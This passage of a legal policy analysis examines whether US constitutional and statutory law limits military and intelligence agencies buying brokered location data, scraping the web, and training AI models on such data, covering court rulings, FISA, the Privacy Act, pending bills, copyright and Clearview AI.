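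The argument that the data is anonymous is also weaker, though the Court did not rule on it directly. Google's data carried no names at the first two steps, yet the majority described every step as part of the search process and told the lower court to test each one. Gorsuch said outright that the first step was a search. In *Carpenter*, the Court had also rejected the idea that records lose protection because the police must draw an inference from them. Matching an advertising ID to a house is an easy inference, and some brokers sell the match. A government lawyer could still point out that Google knew who its users were and was going to name some of them, while a broker may not know whose data it sells.

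The opinion leaves the distinction between buying and compelling in place, and its wording supports both sides. Kagan wrote near the start that the police intrude on a person's privacy when they "demand" location records. But in stating the holding she wrote that the police conducted a search when they "acquired" the records, and elsewhere when they "access" them, and a buyer also acquires and accesses records. She used the phrase "freely passed on to the government," which could be read to cover sales, to explain why a phone user has not really shared anything, in a case where Google had no choice. She was answering the claim that the user gave the information away, so the phrase does not settle Kerr's argument that the company has its own right to give it.

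Brokered data also lacks a feature that the majority stressed in Google's Location History, which users could open and correct. People don't keep a broker's file as a personal record, and most don't know that it exists. Gorsuch's vote is therefore less certain in a case about purchases, because a phone's owner has no contract with the broker and no built-in way to delete the data. These differences might not matter to the other five justices, since Carpenter did not regard his cell-tower records as his own either, and the Court protected them.

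Records other than location data are less likely to be protected. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) points out that the Court framed its holding around location but that its reasoning applies more broadly. But the netflow data that NSA buys, which shows the addresses a connection reached, closely resembles the list of dialled numbers in *Smith*, which the justices have not overruled.

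Even if a military agency lost on all of this, it would have other arguments. The general warrant requirement concerns searches for evidence of crime, and some lower courts have let the government search for foreign intelligence without a warrant. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not cover a search of a foreigner's property in another country. A ruling against purchases would therefore mainly affect the American part of a broker's file, which DIA already keeps separate, and Americans whose phones appear in the foreign part.

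### Training on data already held

If training a model on lawfully obtained data were a second search, it could need its own justification, but no court appears to have considered the question. Judges have usually placed the search at the moment when officials obtain the information. Kagan quoted a 1948 ruling that a search is "good or bad when it starts". Tokson considers the alternative, that an agency invades privacy only when someone looks at the data it bought, but rejects it because courts have little hope of monitoring who looks at data the government already holds. On this approach, whether a search occurred depends on the purchase, and training is not a further search.

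Some judges have treated the later use of data as a separate matter from its collection. Gorsuch counted the officers' examination of Google's data as a search in addition to Google's own. In the case of Agron Hasbajrami, intelligence agencies had lawfully gathered messages without individual warrants under a foreign surveillance programme. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that looking through such a store for one person's messages can be a separate Fourth Amendment event that must itself be reasonable. The trial judge then ruled, in an opinion made public in January 2025, that the government had needed a warrant for such searches, but she let the evidence stand because officials had acted in good faith. Limits on use can also help make a search reasonable. In *Maryland v. King* (2013) the Supreme Court allowed police to take DNA from people under arrest, partly because state law restricted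 how the samples could be used.

These cases don't clearly cover training. Gorsuch takes a search to mean looking through something to find something, and engineers who train a model on location histories are not trying to find 7F3A. Their software reads the phone's rows and adjusts the model's weights. An analyst who later uses the model to predict where 7F3A will be on Thursday is doing something much closer to what the official did in looking up Hasbajrami. A lawyer for the phone's owner could cite another part of *Chatrie*, where Kagan identified the danger as the government's ability to look at anyone's movements whenever it chose. A model trained on everyone's movements might give an agency some of that ability before any analyst used it. Neither side could cite a ruling on a trained model.

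### Why the question stays out of court

Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026), written after *Chatrie*, reports that courts have still not directly decided whether buying brokered location data is equivalent to compelling a company to hand it over. In November 2026, Solove answered only "Maybe" when asked whether the government can still buy from brokers.

The closest decision is *Cooper v. Hutcheson* (2020), from a federal trial court in Missouri. A sheriff's department had paid Securus, a telecommunications company, for a service that located people's phones, and some of those people sued. The judge refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that Securus sold the service only to law enforcement and so, if the allegations were true, was acting jointly with the state and was subject to the Fourth Amendment. The court had not yet considered any evidence. Securus also located phones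 through cell towers, as in *Carpenter*, rather than through data that people had given to apps.

Court cases on purchased data are rare because the people tracked seldom find out, according to *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a *Michigan Law Review* article reviewing Kerr's work. Babel Street's contracts forbid federal agencies to use Locate X data as evidence or even to mention it in legal proceedings, according to Tokson. Investigators can still use the data for a lead and then find the same facts another way. Immigration officers did something like this in Arizona, where Venntel's data showed phones crossing the border at a closed KFC that hid the end of a smuggling tunnel. The officers tipped off the local police, who stopped the owner's car, found drugs and attributed the stop to an "equipment violation".

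A person who is never prosecuted has no trial in which to ask a judge to exclude evidence. While investigating a murder, the Missouri State Highway Patrol used Fog Reveal to reconstruct a month of movements of a phone belonging to the victim's babysitter, who had nothing to do with the crime. Military agencies seldom prosecute anyone, so most of the people in their files also have no trial in which to object.

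A person whose data an agency has bought can sue in federal court only if she has standing, meaning a concrete injury of her own that a court could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court denied standing to lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who believed that the government was intercepting their calls with people abroad, because they could not show that it had done so or was certain to. Plaintiffs challenging bulk data purchases face the same difficulty. Each would have to show that the data included her phone, though the agency keeps the data secret and the records don't include names. Showing that the agency almost certainly holds someone's records would not be enough, because people can assert only their own Fourth Amendment rights.

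If the agency had also trained a model on the purchased data, someone challenging the purchase would need to prove that her data was in the training set, and she would not be able to tell from the model's weights. Tokson expects that people may have to learn of purchases through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records but allows agencies to withhold classified documents.

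## What federal statutes forbid and what pending bills would add

Congress can forbid purchases that the Constitution allows, but so far it has not barred agencies from buying personal data from brokers. The three statutes that come closest date from 1974, 1978 and 1986, when lawmakers were worried about government filing systems, wiretaps and phone companies. Gaps between these laws allow the trade in brokered data.

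### Phone companies, wiretaps and government files

The Stored Communications Act, part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, comes close to banning government purchases of customer records. It bars companies that offer the public phone, email, messaging or online storage services from knowingly giving those records to a government agency. The agency can get them with a warrant, a court order or, for some kinds, a subpoena. The act makes exceptions for emergencies and customer consent but not for payment, so a wireless carrier that sold DIA a log of the cell towers 7F3A had connected to would break the law.

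The Stored Communications Act lets a carrier give records, other than the contents of messages, to anyone who is not a government agency. A broker can therefore obtain these records and sell them to DIA, because a company that offers no communications or storage service has no duties under the act. Similarly, an internet provider could not simply sell NSA netflow records of its customers' connections, but a security company that gathers netflow from many networks can.

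A provider that knew its buyer would pass records to the government might still be "knowingly" giving them to the government, though a chain of resellers makes that knowledge hard to prove. Much location data falls outside the act. The publisher of a weather app, for example, supplies forecasts, which probably does not make it a communications or storage provider. The act also controls only how records leave a company, not what an agency does with records it already holds, so it does not restrict training on them.

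The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs spying inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that officials must generally show a special court probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. This requirement depends on the act's definition of electronic surveillance, which has four branches. Three cover the contents of wire or radio communications, and the fourth covers other information gathered by monitoring inside the country. Every branch involves a surveillance device, and an agency that buys data already collected does not use one. The broker may have collected the data through code inside an app, which a critic could call a device, but the broker runs that code for its own business.

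Section 704 of FISA, which did not depend on the use of a device, barred intelligence agencies from intentionally targeting an American abroad without a court order in circumstances where police at home would need a warrant. After *Chatrie*, a lawyer might have argued that this covered buying the location history of a particular American in Germany. But section 704 expired with the rest of Title VII on 12 June 2026, seventeen days before the ruling.

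Of the three statutes, only the Privacy Act of 1974 regulates what an agency does with personal data after obtaining it, so only that act could apply to training. It protects citizens and permanent residents. Most of its duties apply to a *system of records*, meaning a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or by a number, symbol or other identifier assigned to that person. The agency must publish a notice describing the system, keep only information it needs for an authorised purpose, and let people see and correct their records. It can exempt classified systems from several of these duties.

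An analyst who types in 7F3A is retrieving records by an identifier. A government lawyer could again argue that the code identifies only a device, but that argument would be weaker once the agency has matched the phone to a named soldier. It also matters whether analysts actually search this way, because a federal appeals court held in *Henke v. Department of Commerce* (1996) that an agency does not create a system of records merely by being able to search by name.

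That reading leaves most training outside the act. Training software reads a file in batches, usually in shuffled order, without looking anyone up. A file that engineers keep only for training would probably not be a system of records even if it named every person in it. The weights are even less likely to qualify, since they have no entry for anyone. A model that has memorised personal details and outputs them when a user types a name might be an exception, because it would work rather like a file indexed by name. No court appears to have considered this question.

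Another clause of the Privacy Act is more likely to cover AI training. Agencies may not maintain records of how a person exercises First Amendment rights, such as speech, worship and protest, unless a statute or the person authorises it or the record falls within authorised law enforcement activity. "Maintain" includes collecting and using. In *Albright v. United States* (1980), which concerned a videotape of a meeting, an appeals court held that the clause applies even to records outside a system of records. The CIA can exempt its files from most of the act, but not from this clause.

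If an agency gathers posts in which named Americans argue about an election and trains a language model on them, the training file contains records of political speech even if no one ever searches it, so the agency would need to fit one of the exceptions. With location data, the dispute would be about whether a row placing the identifier 7F3A at a mosque every Friday is a record about a person at all. If the agency deletes the file after training, a challenger would have to argue that the model's weights are themselves a record, which is much harder.

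### Rules for the sellers

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices, but it has no power over what an intelligence agency buys. Its order against X-Mode, which became final in April 2024, bars the company from selling data that shows visits to sensitive places such as clinics and churches. X-Mode must also delete the location data it previously gathered and any products made from it, unless it obtains consent or makes the data harmless. Those products include models and algorithms, so the commission has treated a trained model as something a company may have to destroy because of the data used to train it.

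The X-Mode order's deletion requirement covers only data that X-Mode holds, not copies that defence contractors have already received. The order's definition of location data also excludes data from phones outside the United States that federal agencies use for national security, which is how the military said it used such data.

In December 2024 the commission issued an order, final the next month, against Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, the broker that sold to immigration officers and the IRS. It bars the companies from selling or using sensitive location data, including data from military installations, except in limited circumstances involving national security or law enforcement. If Venntel held 7F3A's rows, it could not sell an advertiser the ones from the clinic or the army base, but it could still sell them to an intelligence agency that met the exception. On the same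 day in December, the commission acted against Mobilewalla, a broker that had collected data from advertising auctions, and barred it from doing so for any purpose except bidding. These orders bind only the companies they name.

The Justice Department's rule on bulk data, in force since 8 April 2025, prohibits every American seller from data brokerage with countries of concern, among them China, Russia and Iran, and with companies and people under their control. For precise location data, meaning data accurate to within 1,000 metres, the ban begins at 1,000 American devices within twelve months. No minimum applies to locations inside more than 700 listed government sites or to data marketed as concerning military and intelligence personnel. When an American company sells such data to any other foreign buyer, the contract must forbid resale to a country of concern.

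The department's rule applies even if the seller has anonymised or encrypted the data. In the February 2024 executive order behind the rule, President Biden warned that adversaries could use bulk data to build and refine AI, and could then use the AI to get more out of the data. In one of the rule's examples, an American company trains a chatbot on bulk personal data and licenses it worldwide. If the company knows or should know that prompts can draw out the training data, selling access to a covered buyer counts as selling the data. In another example, licensing a model to a Chinese or other covered parent company counts as evasion if the purpose is to get at the data in the model.

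None of this restricts the US government. The rule exempts the official business of federal agencies and their contractors, and it would not cover a sale from a broker in Virginia to an agency in Virginia anyway. The government has recognized in law that a location file on 1,000 Americans is dangerous in the wrong hands, that stripping out names does not remove the danger, and that a model can carry the data with it, but it has not applied these findings to its own purchases.

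American forces have since reported the danger the rule was meant to reduce. In a letter that Senator Wyden shared with Reuters in May 2026, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, wrote of "multiple threat reports" that adversaries were using commercial location data to target or watch its personnel. In his own letter, Wyden warned the department that such data shows where troops gather and could guide missiles, drones and roadside bombs. Techdirt's *Enemies Are Exploiting Unregulated Data Broker Location Data* (2026), which quotes both letters, has a headline about adversaries killing troops, but the quoted passages describe reports of targeting and surveillance and no particular attack. The Justice Department's rule may not help much, because it governs American sellers, and an adversary can try a foreign broker or collect from the auctions through a front company.

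### The ban that the House passed

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have closed the gap in the 1986 act. It would have barred law enforcement and intelligence agencies from giving a third party anything of value in exchange for records about Americans or people in the United States if an agency would otherwise have to compel their disclosure. The House passed it on 17 April 2024 by 219 votes to 199. The Senate never voted on it, and it expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

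The bill did not mention training, but an agency cannot train a model on records it may not acquire. It would still have left two gaps for the military. It did not protect foreigners abroad, so agencies could have kept buying the foreign part of a broker's file and training on it. The ban also used the legal definition of the intelligence community, which covers DIA and NSA but not Special Operations Command, the buyer of the Locate X licences.

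### Section 702

The House voted on the purchase ban five days after it voted to renew Section 702 of FISA, and the two issues have been linked since. Section 702, which does not concern data brokers, let agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), there were 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies also receive messages between those targets and Americans, and officials can search the collection for an American's messages without a warrant. Critics see these searches as the same problem as buying Americans' data. In April 2024 an amendment requiring a warrant for such searches failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

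Section 702 also gives reformers bargaining power, because Congress has always passed it with an expiry date. Intelligence officials need a renewal every few years, so members who want a purchase ban try to attach one to the renewal. The House refused an extension on 11 June 2026, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) records, and the law lapsed at the end of the next day.

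The surveillance continues because the FISA court approved a one-year certification in March 2026 and existing orders remain in effect until they expire. The Brennan Center, a policy institute critical of the programme, puts that date at 17 March 2027. After that, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service. Two Senate committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, have asked the administration to find other ways of collecting on the same targets. The account of their letter does not mention commercial data, but buying such data is one method that requires no court order.

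Supporters of Section 702 want to restore it through the annual defence bill before a Congress with Democratic majorities takes office in January 2027. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, supports the programme and warned that a renewal next year would be "a very different 702", according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). On 12 November more than 25 civil society groups urged Congress to keep the renewal out of the defence bill and to end government purchases from data brokers. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November.

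### The Government Surveillance Reform Act

The broadest pending proposal is the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, which Senators Wyden and Mike Lee introduced on 12 March with Elizabeth Warren and Cynthia Lummis. Representatives Warren Davidson and Zoe Lofgren introduced a House version. The act would pair a four-year renewal of Section 702 with warrant rules and a ban on buying Americans' data, according to a summary from Lofgren's office. The official record shows that the Senate bill was referred to the Judiciary Committee, and neither chamber appears to have voted on the proposal. Because Title VII has since expired, the sponsors would probably have to redraft the parts that amend it.

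One title reuses the name of the 2024 bill, but its purchase ban applies to federal law enforcement agencies such as the FBI. When an agency obtains a mixed file, it would have to use all reasonable means to exclude protected personal data. It would have to delete any that remained before using the file operationally or adding it to a dataset meant for operational use. This requirement would cover training data for a model that agents were going to use. An engineer building an experimental model might argue that the use was not yet operational. The limits on searching would not settle the argument, since they concern queries meant to find particular people. The agency would also have to stop any spread of information derived from data it should have destroyed, and a court might apply that requirement to a model's answers.

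Other parts of the bill matter more for the military. Section 301 would forbid federal employees from targeting an American, or anyone in the United States, for foreign intelligence by acquiring location data, browsing history or search history without a court order. That wording covers a DIA analyst or a Special Operations officer who wants 7F3A's movements. It applies less clearly to a purchase of ten million histories, because the engineers who want them are not targeting anybody. Section 404, headed "Prohibition on intelligence acquisition of United States person data", appears to address that gap for intelligence agencies.

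The bill would also require an agency searching Section 702 data to log each query and attribute any automated query to the employee who caused it. This would apply when a language model retrieves messages to answer an analyst's question, but not to a training run, because the bill defines a query as the use of terms to retrieve information.

### The 2027 defence bill

Congress usually puts rules aimed only at the military in the annual defence authorisation bill. In July 2023 the House added to that bill an amendment by Davidson and Sara Jacobs that would have stopped the Defense Department from buying data it would otherwise need a warrant, court order or subpoena to get. Jacobs told the House, "Cash doesn't hold the same legitimacy and authority as a warrant". House and Senate negotiators left the amendment out of the final law.

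The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists no such ban among the floor amendments to the 2027 bill, although the list skips one number. The House adopted, by voice vote, an amendment ordering the department to write common definitions of open-source intelligence, commercially available information and publicly available information. If the new definitions separated bought data from public data, they could change which rules apply to data from brokers, but they would not stop the department from buying it. The House also adopted an amendment that sets up a pilot programme for technology to control what apps transmit from the phones of military personnel. It would protect personnel from brokers without limiting what the department buys from them.

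One of several proposals on AI and surveillance, Representative Valerie Foushee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would bar the department from spending money to develop or use an AI system for domestic surveillance that would violate the Privacy Act or for which police would need a warrant. Its definition of surveillance includes predictive analytics, so it could cover a model that forecasts where 7F3A will go next. But the ban depends on how the system is used, not on what data trained it, and it preserves lawful foreign intelligence work. It would also bring back the unresolved question of whether police need a warrant for data they can buy. The Cloakroom's list does not include the amendment.

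Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would prohibit the department from using AI for domestic mass surveillance. She told NOTUS that she expected it to go into the text of the Senate's defence bill. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a similar proposal in June. Another bill, according to MeriTalk, would restrict the department from using AI to acquire personal data in violation of federal privacy protections. It would do little to restrict purchases of brokered data, because they do not generally violate those protections.

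Section 1637 of the Senate bill, the one provision that deals directly with training, would create contract rules to stop companies from training commercial models on government data (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). Field's comparison of the two chambers' bills lists no matching limit on training government models with citizens' data.

Existing law does a little more for record-keeping. The 2026 defence act requires the department to write, by June 2027, a standard framework for assessing its AI models, including their development documentation. The first required assessments cover only systems with at least 500 users a year and leave out those still in research (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). They would not cover a location model used by a dozen analysts.

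The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In mid-November the two chambers were still negotiating the final text.

### The case against a warrant rule

The intelligence agencies' main objection to a purchase ban is that it would bind only them. The Biden White House argued this in April 2024 when it opposed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. It said foreign adversaries and private companies could still obtain and use the same information, so the country would lose intelligence without Americans gaining any privacy.

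Events since then have weakened the first half of that argument. An American broker that sells a large location file to China now breaks the Justice Department's rule, although foreign resellers and advertising auctions remain possible sources. More importantly, China can blackmail or follow an American at home, but it can't arrest her, put her on a federal watch list or take away her security clearance, as her own government can. The Fourth Amendment exists to limit her own government, regardless of what others do.

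The second half of the argument is stronger. A government can consistently believe that data is dangerous in an enemy's hands and useful in its own, so the Justice Department's findings that the data is sensitive do not prove that American agencies should do without it. Banning agencies from buying the data would also leave the troops in Central Command's reports as exposed as before. Protecting them requires rules on what apps and ad auctions release to anyone, which is why Wyden has called for treating the advertising technology industry as a national security threat. Critics add that agencies buy from the same trade that exposes their own staff.

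One objection to requiring a warrant for bulk data is that it would in effect ban acquiring the data, because a warrant must specify its target. The Government Surveillance Reform Act's exceptions for emergencies and consent help an officer who urgently needs one person's records, but not an engineer who needs bulk data to train a model. Supporters can accept that result because they want to stop mass acquisition, and an agency could still use synthetic data and data about foreigners abroad. It would lose the ability to build models of how Americans move, but the agencies have not publicly said they need that ability.

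Agencies can also object that a mixed file does not show who is American, and a phone in Berlin could indeed belong to an American. But DIA's separate American database shows that an agency can at least sort by location, and the reform bill would require only reasonable efforts to exclude Americans' data.

Some of the public arguments against the bill concern Section 702. The Senate Republican leader's office quoted the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warning that losing Section 702 would increase risk to American forces. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026) published an argument that the reform act repackages ideas Congress rejected in 2024. That is a fair description of the warrant requirement for Section 702 searches, which failed on a tied vote, but the purchase ban won its only House vote that year.

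## Whether agencies may scrape the public web for training data

A ban on buying data would not stop an agency from copying free data. Most posts, photographs and news articles are on web pages that anyone can open, and defence rules count such pages as publicly available information. Companies train many of their AI models on the same material.

Agencies and their contractors can gather training data from the public web by scraping. A scraper is a program that automatically requests web pages in large numbers, saves their text or pictures, and follows their links to further pages. For example, if the Army wanted a model that understands the slang soldiers use on Russian-language forums, its contractor's scraper might copy two million posts, and engineers would remove duplicates and advertisements before fine-tuning a language model on the rest. Fetching the pages raises a question under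 computer-crime law, ignoring the forum's rules under contract law, and copying the posts under copyright law. Privacy law may also protect the people who wrote the posts. The answers often differ for the Army and its contractor.

### Fetching the pages

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal hacking law, makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorized access, and it lets some victims sue. If a website could make a visit unauthorized just by forbidding it, much scraping would be criminal.

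The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use only for police work. The justices held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the database was open to him and the act does not punish a bad motive. The National Law Review's *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* notes their concern that a broader reading would criminalise a vast amount of ordinary computer use.

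In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied similar reasoning to scraping. hiQ, an analytics company, copied public profiles from the networking site LinkedIn, which sent it a letter demanding that it stop. The court doubted that a visit can be "without authorization" where a site normally requires no permission, even after the owner has told a particular visitor to stay away. Farella Braun + Martel's *hiQ's Groundbreaking Injunction Against LinkedIn Reaffirmed* explains that the court compared hacking to breaking and entering, a comparison that does not fit a page open to everyone. The case concerned a preliminary injunction, so the court found only that hiQ had raised a serious question, and its reasoning does not extend to pages behind a password.

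The act also exempts lawfully authorized investigative, protective or intelligence activity by law enforcement and US intelligence agencies. An NSA officer who enters a closed forum may therefore fall outside the act if other law permits the operation. The exception does not mention contractors, or defence offices that do no intelligence work. If the Russian forum required a password, the Army's contractor would have to argue that its scraping was an intelligence agency's own activity.

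### Breaking the website's terms

Many sites forbid scraping in their terms of use. Breaking those terms is not hacking, according to *Once Again, LinkedIn Can't Use CFAA To Stop Unwanted Scraping* (2022), a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, but it can be a breach of contract. Later in 2022, the trial judge in hiQ's case against LinkedIn found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment.

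Only a party to a contract can normally enforce it. Someone who posted on the Russian forum could not sue the scraper for breaking the forum's terms. The forum's owner would have to show that the scraper had accepted those terms, which is difficult if the scraper never logged in. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit the company Bright Data from scraping public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out.

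A suit against the United States is harder still. Only officials with authority to make contracts can bind the government, and an engineer who clicks "I agree" seldom has that authority. A contractor can bind itself by clicking "I agree," and the site can sue it in an ordinary court. A site can also sue a company for getting someone else to break the terms. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, brought both that claim and a copyright claim against the start-up Ross Intelligence, as Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Nobody can sue the government for getting someone to break a contract, because the law that allows suits against it for other wrongs excludes interference with contracts.

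### Copyright claims and section 1498

Copyright usually protects forum posts, photographs and news articles from the moment someone creates them. Scraping makes one copy and training makes more. When the government is responsible for the copying, 28 U.S.C. 1498 replaces the usual copyright lawsuit (the text is in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Law of the United States*). The statute could apply, for example, if an Army contractor copied 10,000 of a publisher's online manuals to train a maintenance model.

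1. The publisher must show infringement. If the training was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent, the government owes nothing. The defence can fail: in 2010 an appeals court rejected it when the Postal Service had put a photograph of a sculptor's war memorial on a stamp.
2. It must show that the United States is answerable for the copying. The statute covers copying by an agency, or by a contractor or subcontractor "acting for the Government and with the authorization or consent of the Government".
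3. It must sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government. It cannot sue the contractor instead.
4. If it wins, it receives "reasonable and entire compensation", including the minimum damages that copyright law sets. That minimum is $750 for each work that qualifies, so 10,000 manuals could bring at least $7.5 million.

The publisher cannot get a court order to stop the training or destroy the model, as it might against a private company, so the Army can keep using the model and pay for the copying. The statute also generally limits recovery to infringements in the three years before the suit, not counting time an agency spends considering a written claim. It excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. An agency can settle a claim before the publisher sues.

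Whether the contractor gets this protection depends on what the government asked it to do. *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 2* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that federal contracts have a standard clause consenting to the use of patents but none for copyrights. Courts usually infer consent from the contracting officer's directions. In a patent case, an appeals court distinguished a contractor that needed the invention to meet its contract from one that merely chose to use it. By analogy, a contract that requires training on the 10,000 manuals would probably protect the contractor. A contract that asks only for a working maintenance model and leaves the contractor to find the data is a weaker basis for protection.

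Military agencies have faced copyright suits over software. The Navy installed a German company's 3D graphics program on hundreds of thousands of computers. The company sued for hundreds of millions of dollars and was awarded $154,400. Another company sued the Army, the Air Force and the NGA in 2016 over its geospatial software, and in 2024 a judge sent the case to trial, according to Crowell & Moring's *Contractor's Copyright Infringement Claims Raise Issues That "Must be Addressed at Trial"* (2024). These companies could find out that agencies were using their software, but a publisher would have much more trouble learning what was in a classified training file.

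Bypassing a paywall raises the separate issue of circumvention. Canadian news publishers who sued Anthropic in October 2026 alleged that it had circumvented their technical protections (Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). The American law on circumvention exempts lawfully authorized intelligence work, including work by federal contractors, whom it protects more clearly than the hacking law does.

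### What the AI training rulings mean for an agency

If training infringes copyright, Section 1498 determines who pays, but US courts have not settled whether training infringes, as Williams (2026) notes in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. To decide whether copying is fair use, judges weigh its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

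In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies on training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training a language model on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, and Mills reports that the settlement was approved in July 2026. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had little evidence of harm, but he suggested that models could damage authors by flooding the market with competing books. The law professor Lee (2025) told a Senate committee that both judges had gone beyond what they needed to decide, Alsup on piracy and Chhabria on market dilution.

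The companies lost the first appeal. Ross had built a search engine for legal questions, and a company it hired wrote about 25,000 training memos, many of them based on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use, because Ross meant to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Ross's product only returned passages from judicial opinions and generated no text, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases.

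An agency would have some advantages under these rulings. The Army does not sell its slang model, and a forum would lose no readers to it. The Army's case would be weaker if it trained a model on a commercial publisher's reference books about weapons and then cancelled its subscription, because the model would replace the books. Under *Bartz*, an agency that used an illicit archive of books would be exposed to a claim even if the training itself was fair.

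The military has come up in these cases mainly as a customer for commercial models. In March 2026, Ross told the Third Circuit that the government "heavily relies on AI models" that need training data, and called a fair-use ruling "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). The court treated the dispute as an ordinary copyright case and ruled against Ross.

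On 1 September the Justice Department made a similar argument in support of OpenAI, which the *New York Times* and other publishers are suing in Manhattan. In its filing, available in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), the department cites military uses of AI that include analysing intelligence and recommending targets for missile strikes, and warns that rules making AI harder to develop would help foreign adversaries. The department also called the idea of harm through dilution "deeply flawed", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026). The court is free to disregard the government's view. The Intercept is itself suing OpenAI.

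A footnote in the filing is equally important for section 1498. The government does not contend that it authorized or consented to the training, or that OpenAI did it for the benefit of the United States. If it had, OpenAI could have argued that the publishers must sue the government instead, with taxpayers paying any damages. Shimel (2026), in *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security*, objects to this arrangement from a publisher's side and asks who should bear the cost if the country needs privately financed writing for a national project. The department argues that training is fair use, so there is no cost to assign. The judge had not ruled by 2 November, when Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported that the publishers' claims covered 10.8 million works.

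### Clearview AI, from photographs to soldiers

Copyright in a photograph protects the photographer rather than the person pictured. Clearview AI, an American company, has used crawlers to copy billions of photographs of faces from the public web. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* describes how software then maps each face to a vector, a list of numbers. A neural network trained on many photographs produces similar vectors for pictures of the same person and different vectors for pictures of different people. When a client uploads a photograph, the software finds the closest vectors in the database and returns the matching pictures with links to their sources. Clearview can delete a person's pictures and vectors, but that does not undo any influence the person's face had on the network's weights.

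Clearview's military work includes a small 2021 US Air Force contract to study face recognition in augmented-reality glasses. Ukraine's defence ministry began using Clearview's database, free of charge, in March 2022. The company's chief executive said that more than two billion of its images came from VKontakte, a Russian social network, which made the database useful for identifying Russian soldiers, including the dead.

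American law has done little to keep federal agencies from using data scraped from the public web. A 2022 settlement under an Illinois biometric privacy law barred Clearview AI from selling access to its database of scraped face photos to most private companies, but federal agencies can still buy access. European regulators have gone further. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview disputes that European law applies to it.

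Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview about £7.5 million in May 2022. The company won its appeal in the first tribunal, which reasoned that Clearview's clients were foreign law-enforcement or national-security bodies. According to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection*, the tribunal treated Clearview's own work as falling under an exclusion for activities beyond the scope of EU law.

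The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. Its judgment, *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), rejects the exclusion and gives a wide meaning to monitoring people's behaviour, the activity that can bring a foreign company under the law. Monitoring does not require a human watcher, and the law also covers a company whose processing relates to monitoring by someone else. According to EM Law (2025), a private supplier does not gain a state's immunity by serving its agencies. The ruling decided only that the regulator had jurisdiction over Clearview, and it does not cover the foreign agencies themselves. Collecting a fine from a company with no British office would also be difficult.

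### Buying a model that is already trained

An agency can avoid most of these questions by acquiring a model after a company has done the scraping. The developer fetched the pages and broke any website terms, so the hacking and contract claims are against the developer. Under the intelligence agencies' interim guidance, acquiring the model does not generally count as collecting its training data. The copyright claim over training is also against the developer, since it copied the works for its own business and without the government's authorization, as the Justice Department says of OpenAI in its footnote.

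The agency still does some copying of its own. If a model outputs a memorised passage from a newspaper article and an analyst saves it, the newspaper might have a claim against the United States. Installing the model on a classified network also copies its weights, and courts disagree about whether weights can contain copies of the works used to train them. In November 2025 a London judge held that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy of its training pictures. A week later a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they had memorised. If an American court agreed with the Munich court, each government installation could be a separate infringement under section 1498. The copyright owner could claim money but could not stop the government from using its copy. A court order against the developer could still cut off updates and support.

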